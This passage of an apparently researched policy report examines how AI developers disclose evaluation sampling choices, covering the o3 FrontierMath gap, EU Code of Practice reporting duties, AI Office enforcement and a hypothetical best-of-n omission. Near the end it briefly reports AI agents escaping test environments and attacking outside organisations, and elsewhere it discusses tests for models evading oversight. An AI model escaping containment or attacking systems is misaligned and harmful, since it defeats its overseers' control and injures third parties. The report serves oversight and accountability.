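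OpenAI added a fourth explanation. Candid.Technology reports that Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released model for cost and practical use, so it could perform differently from the December version. Outside tests by the ARC Prize Foundation supported this. The released o3 also did much worse than the preview in those tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

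The sources do not report how much each factor contributed. Only OpenAI could separate the factors, because that would require running the December model with ordinary software, and the released model with its internal software, on the same problems.

OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's later figure, so none of this shows that OpenAI lied. A reader who noticed both scores would have been less surprised in April, but the higher one made the headlines. For someone deciding whether to buy access to o3, Epoch AI's 10% was more useful because it described a model they could use.

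Both figures also depended on a faulty test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Rerunning a test cannot reveal a wrong answer key, because the same mistake will affect the second score. Someone reading the problems and the model's answers can find the mistake, but almost no one has access to FrontierMath's private problems.

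### Funding and publication terms

OpenAI was one of the few organisations with access to the FrontierMath problems, because it had paid for them. Epoch AI set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, after criticism that the arrangement had been made public too late. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It could see the statements and solutions for all but a planned set of 50, for which it would receive only the statements.

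The agreement also barred Epoch AI from revealing OpenAI's involvement without OpenAI's permission, which Epoch AI received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying.

Epoch AI replied that it needed substantial resources to build a test of this size and had approached several funders before settling on OpenAI. It said it remained free to test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, and that the 50 withheld solutions would let it check whether a model did worse on problems whose answers its developer had never seen. It conceded that it should have been more open, and promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they take part.

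The o3 result is the best evidence of Epoch AI's independence, since Epoch AI published a figure less than half as high as its funder's. One case cannot show that funding never influences an evaluator, especially in less visible choices such as which tests to run. The contract's permission clause was a more serious problem than the money, because for a time it kept readers from learning about a conflict of interest that they could otherwise have allowed for.

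The withheld set is a sound idea, but it is imprecise. A score of 25% on its 50 problems has a standard error of about 6 points, so a model would have to do far worse there than on the other problems before anyone could conclude that access to the solutions had helped.

### Access and cost

Epoch AI can test a released model through the public interface without special permission, even if the developer would prefer no test. It has no results of its own for models that companies use only internally. The developer decides which evaluators can test a model before release or with its safeguards switched off.

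Government programmes have not removed this dependence. In PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the US standards institute describes a scheme that tests submitted models on data their developers have not seen. Developers would find it hard to prepare a model for the questions, and NIST rather than the developer controls the procedure. But participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a poor result can choose not to submit its model.

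A government can also test a model without telling the public how. The White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. It disclosed neither the document nor the metrics, Sherri Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Officials may learn a great deal from such tests, but the tests don't help a reader compare two published scores.

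Some secrecy is justified. ISED advises evaluators to withhold dangerous material, methods of defeating safeguards, and enough of the questions to keep them out of training data. It distinguishes between what evaluators can tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. As with model cards, none of these reasons justifies withholding the number of attempts or the temperature. Most third-party records in the audit by Reuel and colleagues also lacked basic settings.

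Cost limits how often evaluators can repeat a test. Epoch AI allows a model up to a million tokens per FrontierMath problem, and 326 of the current problems are private. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, one run on the private problems could cost up to about $3,300, and 16 runs more than $50,000. A developer pays only its own computing costs, so it can afford many more attempts. The network has not settled which practices evaluators with small budgets should put first.

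An outside evaluator's lower score may also come from an error in its own test. Epoch AI says the biggest source of evaluation errors is faults at the companies that serve models, so a developer can fairly ask which provider the evaluator used. When a developer serves its own model, the evaluator can avoid the problem by using the developer's interface. Open models are harder because many companies serve them. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI tested one such model, GLM-4.6, on GPQA-Diamond through 15 providers and found that its scores varied widely.

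Evaluators accused of using unfair settings respond mainly by publishing them. Epoch AI releases code that is the same as, or very close to, what it ran, and Artificial Analysis lists its prompts, step limits and judges. A developer who thinks a token limit was too low can then rerun the test with a higher one. An evaluator can't do the same when the developer keeps its own settings secret. Epoch AI could publish the gap on FrontierMath and suggest reasons for it, but it had no power to obtain OpenAI's logs from December.

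## The EU Code of Practice: what a provider must file about sampling

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires companies that offer the most advanced AI models to describe their evaluations to a regulator, the AI Office. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how they can meet this requirement. Companies that follow the Code must tell the AI Office much more about their tests than they have to tell the public. But the Code never mentions temperature, the number of attempts or the number of runs, so whether a company has to report them depends on how the AI Office interprets some very general phrases.

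### The law and the Code

Under the AI Act, a provider is a company that places a model on the EU market. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models, except some open-source ones, to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which are broadly frontier models whose harms could spread widely. These providers must evaluate their models with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art.

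Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain. Its second section, which applies only to models with systemic risk, requires a detailed description of evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria and metrics, but does not mention sampling.

Independent experts drafted the Code, which was published on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk. The Transparency chapter includes a documentation form, but the Safety and Security chapter covers the evaluation details in Section 2 of Annex XI, according to Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial web edition by one of the drafters.

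A company that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the Act and demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signing is a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but following the Code is not conclusive proof of it. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

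The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list, and neither are DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the main Chinese developers of open models.

### What the Model Report must describe

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out ten commitments in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The seventh requires a signatory to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market.

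Under Measure 7.3, the report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. It must also describe how the company conducted and scored the evaluations, what the tasks were, and how the company elicited the model. The report must compare scores across model versions and settings, and with human results where they exist.

These requirements cover tests of dangerous capabilities and behaviour. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A mathematics score in a launch post would normally fall outside the Model Report, even if the company needed many attempts to get it.

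For the tests that fall inside it, the table compares the eight facts in a usable sampling disclosure with the closest wording in the Code.

| Fact | Closest wording | Does it cover the fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A description of each version on the market | Yes |
| Attempts per task | "how the evaluations were conducted" | On a natural reading |
| Temperature and reasoning effort | Score comparisons "across the evaluation settings" | On a natural reading |
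| Token or time limit | How the company elicited the model, with test-time compute as an example | Probably |
| Rule for selecting outputs | "how the model evaluations were scored" | Probably |
| Number of runs, including discarded ones | "all results" relevant to the risks | Arguably |
| Exclusions | Nothing specific | Doubtful |
| What the error bar covers | Nothing specific | No |

(Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while answering, for instance to reason for longer or to draw more answers.)

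The phrase "all results" could cover the discarded runs that STREAM does not cover, since those runs also produced results and are relevant to how capable the model is. But a company could argue that a discarded run was a failed trial of the test software rather than a result, and the Code has no rule for telling the two apart.

The wording on methods is easier to satisfy without being informative. Consider an invented entry in a Model Report:

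> We gave the model each task through our standard testing software, with full access to tools. An automated grader marked the answers. The model solved 31% of the tasks.

This describes how the company ran the test, elicited the model and scored the answers. But the 31% could still come from a single attempt at each task or from the best of 20 attempts.

The AI Office would have a good argument that the entry is inadequate. Signatories accept that every measure should be read in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and nobody can assess a 31% success rate without knowing how many attempts it took. But the company could reply, perhaps sincerely, that it had answered every question in the Code. The omission gives the AI Office a reason to ask for more information but is not a clear breach.

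The AI Office may also get these details after launch. If the Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can file the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must justify releasing the model but can leave out the descriptions of how the company ran its evaluations.

### Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility

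Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to have "high scientific and technical rigour", which it divides into three qualities. The definitions are in the Code's glossary:

- Internal validity means that results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting, with no flaws of method that could undermine them.
- External validity means that results are a suitable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test.
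- Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, techniques, code and conditions.

The glossary lists some statistical requirements under internal validity: large enough sample sizes, measures of statistical significance and statistical power (the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size), and repeated runs under different conditions.

However, these are only examples of how a company can demonstrate internal validity. The drafters were careful about such wording. They define "including" as introducing a minimum that signatories must meet, but they use "e.g." for the statistical items. A company could therefore claim internal validity if it ran a test once, kept the questions out of its training data and inspected the outputs closely.

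Reproducibility looks like a firmer basis for demanding the settings, since nobody can repeat a test under the same conditions without knowing them. But here too the glossary offers alternatives, such as giving the AI Office adequate data, code and documentation, or using publicly available interfaces, technical standards and tools. A company that chose the second could plausibly say it had met the definition without reporting a temperature.

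#### What the drafters removed

Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates the first three drafts to 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* went further on statistics than the final version:

| Subject | Second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size, significance and power | Examples of internal validity | Examples of internal validity |
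| Random seeds | An example of internal validity | Not mentioned |
| Repeated runs | An example of internal validity | An example of internal validity |
| Uncertainty in evaluation results | A commitment to report it, with a suggested target of 100% of evaluations | No general duty to report it |
| Reproduction of results | A suggested target of 50% of evaluations for the highest risk tier | An example of reproducibility, with no target |

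The most important loss is the commitment on uncertainty. An official could have checked it by looking for an error bar beside each result, although the draft did not require companies to state what the error bar covered. The final Code requires a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in the company's risk assessment, so a company has to think about uncertainty, but it doesn't have to report a range for each score.

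The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the numerical targets, and the chairs explained that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. They were right to drop some of the targets. One was for 75% of evaluations to show "high internal and external validity", which a company could have met by rating its own evaluations generously.

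Under the second draft, signatories were also to aim for the standards of scientific peer review, and to have key results on the most severe risks reviewed as thoroughly as a submission to a major machine-learning conference. For sampling, that would have been a low standard, because NeurIPS checks little about it.

### Elicitation and the budget for re-runs

Appendix 3.2, on elicitation, provides the strongest basis for requiring companies to report the number of attempts. It requires a company's methods to be at least state of the art, to minimise the risk of underestimating the model, and to match what relevant "misuse actors" could do. Someone trying to misuse a model can usually try again after a failure, so a company that tests each task once has not matched a realistic attacker who would try it 100 times. Measure 7.3 then requires the company to describe this elicitation to the AI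 Office, and a description without the number of attempts would omit one of the attacker's main advantages.

The second draft would have had companies put roughly as much effort into elicitation for the most severe risks as into their leading non-safety research projects. That would have been harder to measure, but it addressed companies' temptation to make too few attempts when testing for dangerous capabilities.

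Appendix 3.4 requires evaluators to have enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and re-runs, and enough staff and engineering support to find bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

Having a budget for re-runs does not oblige evaluators to carry them out. But the company must describe its evaluators' resources in the Model Report, so the AI Office can compare them with the results. If a team had enough computing power for 20 runs and the report contains one, the AI Office can ask about the other 19.

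These rules apply to the full risk assessment that a signatory completes before launch. The lighter tests it runs between full assessments do not have to meet the appendix's standards of rigour or elicitation.

### What five random samples can show

Measure 7.3 also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the AI Office asks for more, the company must supply a "sufficiently large number". The samples are meant to let officials interpret the results independently.

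If a behaviour appears in a share p of the outputs, the probability of seeing it at least once in n random samples is

1 − (1 − p)^n

This assumes that the evaluation produced many more outputs than the AI Office receives. For five samples it gives:

| Share of outputs with the behaviour | Chance of seeing it in five samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
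| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,995 |

Five samples are therefore useful for exposing common faults in a test. If a low token limit cut off half the answers, an official would almost certainly see at least one unfinished answer. The inputs would also show how the company prompted the model, and a long record of an agent's actions could show which tools the agent had.

Danger tests, however, are often meant to detect rare behaviour. If a model tries to evade oversight in one output in 100, a set of five samples will contain no example of it 95% of the time. Even when none of the five samples shows the behaviour, it could still occur in as many as 45% of outputs, at the 95% confidence level.

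A Model Report with 40 evaluations would contain at least 200 samples, enough combined for an 87% chance of seeing a behaviour that appears in 1% of outputs in every evaluation. But combining samples doesn't help with behaviour that appears in only one kind of test. The Code partly deals with this by requiring companies to include any records of a model's actions that materially affect the understanding of a risk, even if the random draw misses them. This requirement depends on the company noticing the records and judging them important.

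Five samples are also too few to check a score. If the company reports 70% and that is accurate, at least three of the five answers will be correct 84% of the time. If the true score is only 50%, this will still happen half the time.

The Code also does not specify which outputs to sample from. If a company generates 32 answers to each question and submits one, the samples could come from all the answers or only from the submitted ones. Sampling only the submitted answers would hide the other 31 attempts at each question. The better reading is that every attempt is an output of the evaluation, and the AI Office could confirm this.

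#### Why the draw has to be verifiable

These probabilities hold only if the draw is random. A company could draw five outputs, dislike them, and draw again, and no one could tell from the set it filed. If 10% of outputs contain an embarrassing behaviour, a single draw of five has a 59% chance of being free of it, but a company that drew three times would have a 93% chance of getting at least one such set.

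The Code has no procedure to prevent this, but a workable one is simple:

1. The company numbers every output from every run. It sends the AI Office a hash of each one, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if anybody alters the text.
2. After receiving the hashes, the AI Office picks five numbers at random.
3. The company sends those five outputs.
4. The AI Office recomputes the hashes to confirm that the company has not edited or swapped anything.

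The order of the steps matters because, if the company knew the five numbers in advance, it could put harmless outputs in those positions on the list.

This procedure would also help check the sampling disclosure. A company that reports ten attempts at each of 200 tasks should send 2,000 hashes, and if it sends 2,600, the other 600 need an explanation. But a company that left three whole runs off the list would still pass, because hashes can protect a list from later changes but can't prove that it was complete.

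### External evaluators and the exemptions

Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to test the model themselves and also have qualified independent external evaluators test it, with enough access, time and computing power. Signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the external tests without permission. Under Measure 7.4, the Model Report must include any available reports from these evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings.

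Under one of two exemptions, a company can go without external evaluators if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds no qualified ones. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

The other exemption is for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The company compares the new model with a reference model already on the market. The company must foresee no materially different risk scenarios and know of no differences that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.

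Here the sampling procedure can determine which duties apply. Suppose a new model is truly three points better than the reference model on a test of 198 questions with the spread of difficulty in Miller's example. If the company runs each model once, the new model has about a 23% chance of scoring no higher than the reference model. If the company runs the new model five times and reports the lowest score, that chance rises to about 54%.

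The requirement that *all* scores be no higher is a good safeguard. On five independent tests of this kind, the better model would pass by luck less than 0.1% of the time. That rises to about 5% if the company picks the lowest of five runs on each test. The company must also justify its claim in the Model Report and leave a wide enough margin for measurement error. Still, an official reviewing that justification needs to know the number of runs, because the company has an incentive to report low scores.

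Besides skipping the external test, a company whose model qualifies for the exemption does not have to publish a summary of its Model Report. It is also exempt from a separate duty to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after launch, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. Free access would remove the cost that limits how often outsiders can repeat a test, and the same provision normally bars a company from delaying publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

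#### Who counts as qualified and independent

The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. It does not specify when a fee creates financial dependence, which is a problem because someone has to pay for the tests.

The AI Office has started to fill it. It invited experts to a workshop on qualifications and independence in the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June. It selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them took part online on 15 July. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, the AI Office presented a proposed system for scoring evaluators. Participants were broadly positive, but raised questions and concerns and suggested criteria for scoring financial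 and management independence. The AI Office calls its position provisional.

A scoring system should make it harder for a company to hire a friendly or incompetent evaluator. But the score rates the organisation rather than its disclosure, so a well-qualified evaluator can still forget to state how many attempts it made. The AI Office could also ask evaluators to disclose how they sampled as part of the scoring.

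### What the public sees

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Under Measure 10.1, companies must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results and strategies, for at least ten years after putting the model on the market, and the AI Office can request it. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment, so an official could ask why a company chose five attempts instead of 50. The measure does not explicitly require them to keep every output or the log of every run.

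The public gets much less information. Measure 10.2 requires a company to publish a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company can remove material to protect security or sensitive commercial information. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, so it could meet this standard without including anything about sampling.

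Confidentiality makes some disclosures easier to obtain. A company that would never publish how its product selects among draft answers might tell a regulator that has to keep the information secret. But unless companies publish their Model Reports, outsiders can't study them as Reed and colleagues studied model cards, and only the AI Office can count how many state the number of attempts. The office could publish that count without naming companies or revealing their secrets.

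### How precise the duties should be

Some in industry thought the drafts were already too detailed. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, calls parts of the third draft overly complex, inflexible and beyond what the AI Act requires. Its main complaint about evaluations is about compulsory external testing. It argues that the Act lets providers choose internal or external tests, and that requiring external ones would use up scarce resources for unclear benefit, because there are few qualified assessors and no settled way to judge their work.

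The submission also objects to detailed credentials for a company's own evaluators, such as a PhD, because large companies divide the work among people with very different backgrounds. In the final Code, a PhD is one of several indicative qualifications, and equivalent experience is enough.

The point about scarce assessors is reasonable, and the final Code addresses it by exempting providers whose search for assessors fails. None of this is much of an argument against reporting temperature or the number of runs, which a company already knows and can write down in minutes. The submission's nearest objection to sampling disclosure is to documenting how much computing a model uses when it answers, on the grounds that this falls outside the Act. That figure could reveal something about a product's costs, unlike the number of attempts in a biology test.

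A better argument for general wording is that precise rules go out of date. A rule written around temperature might miss the level of reasoning effort, which can matter more for a reasoning model. In the third draft, the chairs' principles included making the Code future-proof and making its measures specific enough to be clear to companies how to meet them. On sampling, the final text meets the first principle much better than the second.

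Precise guidance could be published outside the Code, where it would be easier to update. *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), which the policy research institute RAND released two months before the final version of the Code, collects practices that may promote internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. It sorts them by stage, from designing an evaluation to documenting it.

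The AI Office could do something similar without reopening the Code, because signatories accept that they should read it together with the office's guidance. The office also chairs a taskforce of signatories whose job is to help them apply the Code consistently. With a one-page form asking for the eight facts, companies would know what to write, and officials could spot a missing answer without debating what "conducted" means.

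### How OpenAI describes its compliance

On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), a statement on how its practices align with the EU's rules. The statement cites the company's pre-release testing, system cards, network of outside testers and work with the American and British government institutes. It does not mention how many attempts OpenAI makes in a test or whether the company reports that number.

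OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) released on 28 May, is more detailed. It is a public summary of the safety framework the Code requires and also covers Californian law. OpenAI records its risk assessments in Model Reports and publishes details in system cards or elsewhere when a model launches. It decides at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

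One passage in OpenAI's framework bears directly on sampling. It treats a one-time elicitation of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because better methods may bring out more in real use. This is the right way to interpret a danger test, so a low score should offer little reassurance. But the framework does not commit OpenAI to reporting how many attempts produced the bound.

The Code requires signatories to analyse the risk of harmful manipulation, partly through model evaluations. OpenAI, however, considers many manipulation risks better suited to monitoring after launch than to model evaluations before it. A company that runs no evaluation has no sampling procedure to disclose and no outputs from which to draw five samples.

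The framework is also looser than the Code on outside testing. It says OpenAI "may" seek input from external experts, including independent evaluators, whereas Appendix 3.5 makes external evaluation the default. This does not show a breach, since the document is only a summary and OpenAI does describe working with outside testers. If OpenAI released a covered model without an independent evaluation, it would have to explain in the Model Report which exemption applied.

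## How regulators check disclosures and punish failures

The European Commission can compel an AI company to answer questions about its sampling procedure and fine it for false answers. No conference, journal or outside evaluator can do either. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026 and exercises them mainly through the AI Office. It has begun enforcement, but no public action has yet dealt with how a company reported its evaluation results.

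Three US states have also passed laws on advanced AI. These laws apply to sampling details only indirectly, but California's covers some misleading public statements that EU law addresses less directly.

### Requesting documents and logs

The European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as a first tool of choice for the AI Office, and says the office may use its formal powers when these are not enough. In a dialogue, an official can ask how many attempts produced a score.

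The European Commission's first formal power is to request information. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets it demand the documentation that the Act requires, plus any additional information it needs to assess compliance. Officials can use this power to check that the documentation is complete, by comparing it with a list of facts and asking for whatever is missing.

Officials can also use Article 91 to partly check a disclosure's accuracy, because the "additional information" they request can include logs. If a company reports five runs and its logs contain eight, officials can see the mismatch. But the company chooses which files to send, and Article 91 does not let officials search its servers for the rest. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* mentions that amendments in July 2026 added powers of inspection. These appear to cover certain AI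 systems, such as those built into large online platforms, rather than model providers' evaluation records.

In a formal request, the Commission must specify what information it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company asked to "describe the evaluation methodology" could send back the vague paragraph it had already filed, but it would find it much harder to avoid a question about the number of outputs per task.

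### Testing the model

The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows this when the information the office has requested is not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), source code and hosting infrastructure. This access can match or exceed what the company's own employees have. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. This is far more access than Epoch AI had when it tried to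 explain the gap in o3's FrontierMath scores. If a company still has the version it tested, the Commission could ask for that version instead of the released one.

Two of the rules are especially useful for repeating a test. The Commission can set a minimum access speed, so a company cannot make 20 runs impractical by serving the model slowly. It can also require the company to stop logging the Commission's activity, which makes it harder for the company to learn the test questions or adjust the model to them.

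The rules on experts also go further than the Code's definition of independence. The Commission must consider any contracts between an expert and any model provider over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared ownership, management or staff. A company can object to the choice of expert.

Like any re-run, such a test checks the accuracy of the score rather than the disclosure, and the AI Office would still need the company's logs to count how many runs the company made.

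### Ordering changes and imposing fines

Article 93 lets the Commission order a company to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* This power is for correcting problems rather than finding them. If a company left out the number of runs, a proportionate order would be to complete the documentation and resubmit it.

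A company under investigation can also offer commitments to address a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding. The Commission could use this power to improve disclosure. For example, a company whose danger tests had proved unreliable might commit to reporting every run in its next Model Report.

Fines are the last step in enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps them at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Article 101 sets the same maximum for every type of violation, although Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for failures to supply information.

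The Commission can fine a company only if it shows that the company intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, mishandled a request for information, ignored an order, or refused access to a model. Mishandling a request includes supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information".

That phrase is most naturally read as covering answers to formal requests. A Model Report that a company files under the Code without such a request is not an answer to one. If the report is false, the Commission would probably have to show that the company had broken one of the Act's substantive rules. A false answer to a formal request for the same information under Article 91 is punishable in itself. The AI Office should therefore ask about sampling in a formal request whenever the answer matters, even if the Model Report already seems to contain it.

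The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Commission can reopen a closed case if it later learns that it relied on misleading information.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office began with more scientific support than it would need just to review paperwork. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser, with model testing and evaluation among his subjects. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports the office.

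The EU's AI Office is still small for the job. Christoph notes that the unit overseeing the riskiest models has few staff, and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Staff numbers matter for checking sampling disclosures because comparing a Model Report with complete logs takes much longer than looking for a blank field.

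The office also opened three channels for reports of violations, and PPC Land's account shows how differently they treat someone who suspects a false score:

- The general complaint tool excludes the articles on general-purpose models, so a researcher who could not reproduce a company's result could not use it for that.
- Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider. They must give their names, and the provider may see the file, so a small firm would be accusing a supplier it depends on.
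- People with a professional connection to a provider can report violations anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

The whistleblower channel is the most promising for checking sampling disclosures. A re-run cannot show that a team made eight runs and reported five, but an employee who knows this can tell officials and identify which logs to request.

The first formal requests went out on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), a lawyer whose firm represents model providers reports that companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include evaluation. Heaton (2026), in *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier*, a commentary for small British businesses, says the requests covered model security, independent external evaluations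 and monitoring after release.

This is the closest any known enforcement step has come to evaluation reporting. But a company can answer a question about who tested its model without saying how many attempts the testers made.

The better-known cases concern AI agents that escaped from test environments. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the AI Office asked the companies about every such escape, any effects in the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security.

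*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Act exempts research activities, so lawyers also dispute whether it covers the incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

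The dispute also matters for sampling, because if the exemption covers work inside a laboratory before release, companies may argue that early evaluation runs are also research and that the AI Office has no right to see their logs. The argument would be weak for any run that contributed to a score in a Model Report, since the company relied on that run to justify releasing the model. It would be stronger for discarded runs, which checkers most need to see.

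Regulators have not yet brought a case over sampling disclosure, but it is too early to call that a failure. Christoph points out that the Commission opened proceedings against several large platforms soon after the EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to them, but issued no fines in the first year. Agents that hack other organisations are also a more urgent problem than a failure to report the number of attempts.

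### A hypothetical best-of-n omission

Suppose a company tests whether its model helps with dangerous requests and writes in its Model Report, "We gave the model 500 harmful requests. It gave harmful help in 2% of cases."

The report omits that the company generated four answers to each request and graded only the one a safety filter rated best. Customers get a single answer, without this selection.

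If the filter always finds a safe answer when there is one, a harmful result requires all four answers to be harmful. If every request also carries the same risk and the four answers are independent, the chance that a single answer is harmful is the fourth root of 0.02, or about 38%. At the other extreme, 2% of requests always produce harmful answers and the rest never do, so the rate for single answers is also 2%. The filed score is therefore compatible with a model that gives harmful answers nearly 20 times as often as reported.

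The five random samples that the company must file might not reveal any of this, especially if it draws them only from the graded answers. An official who noticed that the report did not explain how the company chose its answers could send a formal request such as this:

> For each evaluation, state how many outputs the model produced per task, how you chose the output you graded, and how many complete runs you made, including any you did not report. Supply the evaluation code and the log of every output.

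Several records together could settle the matter. The code would show whether it requested four answers and passed them to a filter. If it did, the output log should contain 2,000 answers rather than 500, and the company's general usage records, which the evaluation team may not control, should show a matching number of tokens.

The grading file would be needed as well as the count, because best-of-four and an average of four ordinary runs both produce 2,000 answers. Averaging requires grades for all 2,000, while best-of-four requires grades for only the 500 that the filter selected.

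If the company had not kept these records, the AI Office could test the model itself with one answer per request. If it found harmful help in 20% of cases, the gap of 18 points would be more than nine standard errors, which is too large to be luck, although a difference in prompts might explain it. If it found a rate of 3%, the gap would be only about one standard error and the test would be inconclusive.

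#### Which rule the company broke

Failing to disclose a filter that picks which answers are graded most clearly breaches the Code's duty to describe scoring, because the filter is part of scoring, but the fines are for breaking the Act, not the Code.

The best basis in the Act is probably the documentation duty in Article 53, because Annex XI lists evaluation strategies among the things that the documentation must cover. Article 55's duty to use state-of-the-art protocols is a less certain basis, because the company could argue that filtering answers is a legitimate protocol and that its only fault was describing it badly.

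The company's response matters more. If it answers the request truthfully, the Commission is dealing with an incomplete document from a company that cooperated. The Commission could order a corrected report, and any fine would have to be proportionate to the omission. If the company answers "one output per task" and the logs show four, it has supplied incorrect information in response to a formal request. It would struggle to deny that this was at least negligent, because its own code contained the number.

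A company that omits a sampling detail can therefore wait to see whether anyone asks, and correct the record with little penalty if they do. The AI Office could remove much of this advantage by routinely sending every provider the same sampling questions. Christoph similarly recommends asking all signatories to show how they are meeting their commitments across the whole Code.

The Commission has five years from the violation to impose a fine. Each request for information or other investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. Because the Code's record-keeping rule does not explicitly cover every log, the Commission might open a case in the fourth year and find a complete written account but no records to check it against.

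### A public taxonomy of evaluation choices

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access to documents will not be enough, because companies make many value judgements during testing and present them as technical methods. The Code specifies the stages at which a company must disclose something but lets the company decide what is relevant, so the AI Office cannot recognise these choices as value judgements.

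Her best example comes from OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because it assumed the model could have done the task. If a hypothetical model completes 30 of 100 tasks, refuses 20 and fails at 50, its score is 50% under OpenAI's rule, 30% if refusals count as failures and 37.5% if the evaluator excludes them.

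OpenAI made a cautious choice and disclosed it. Martino Lena objects that OpenAI did not identify it in the card as a choice about which kind of error to prefer, and is not required to. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's lifecycle where such judgements are unavoidable. Companies would record their decisions, and the principles behind them, in the taxonomy. They would still decide for themselves, but the office could compare companies and question the outliers.

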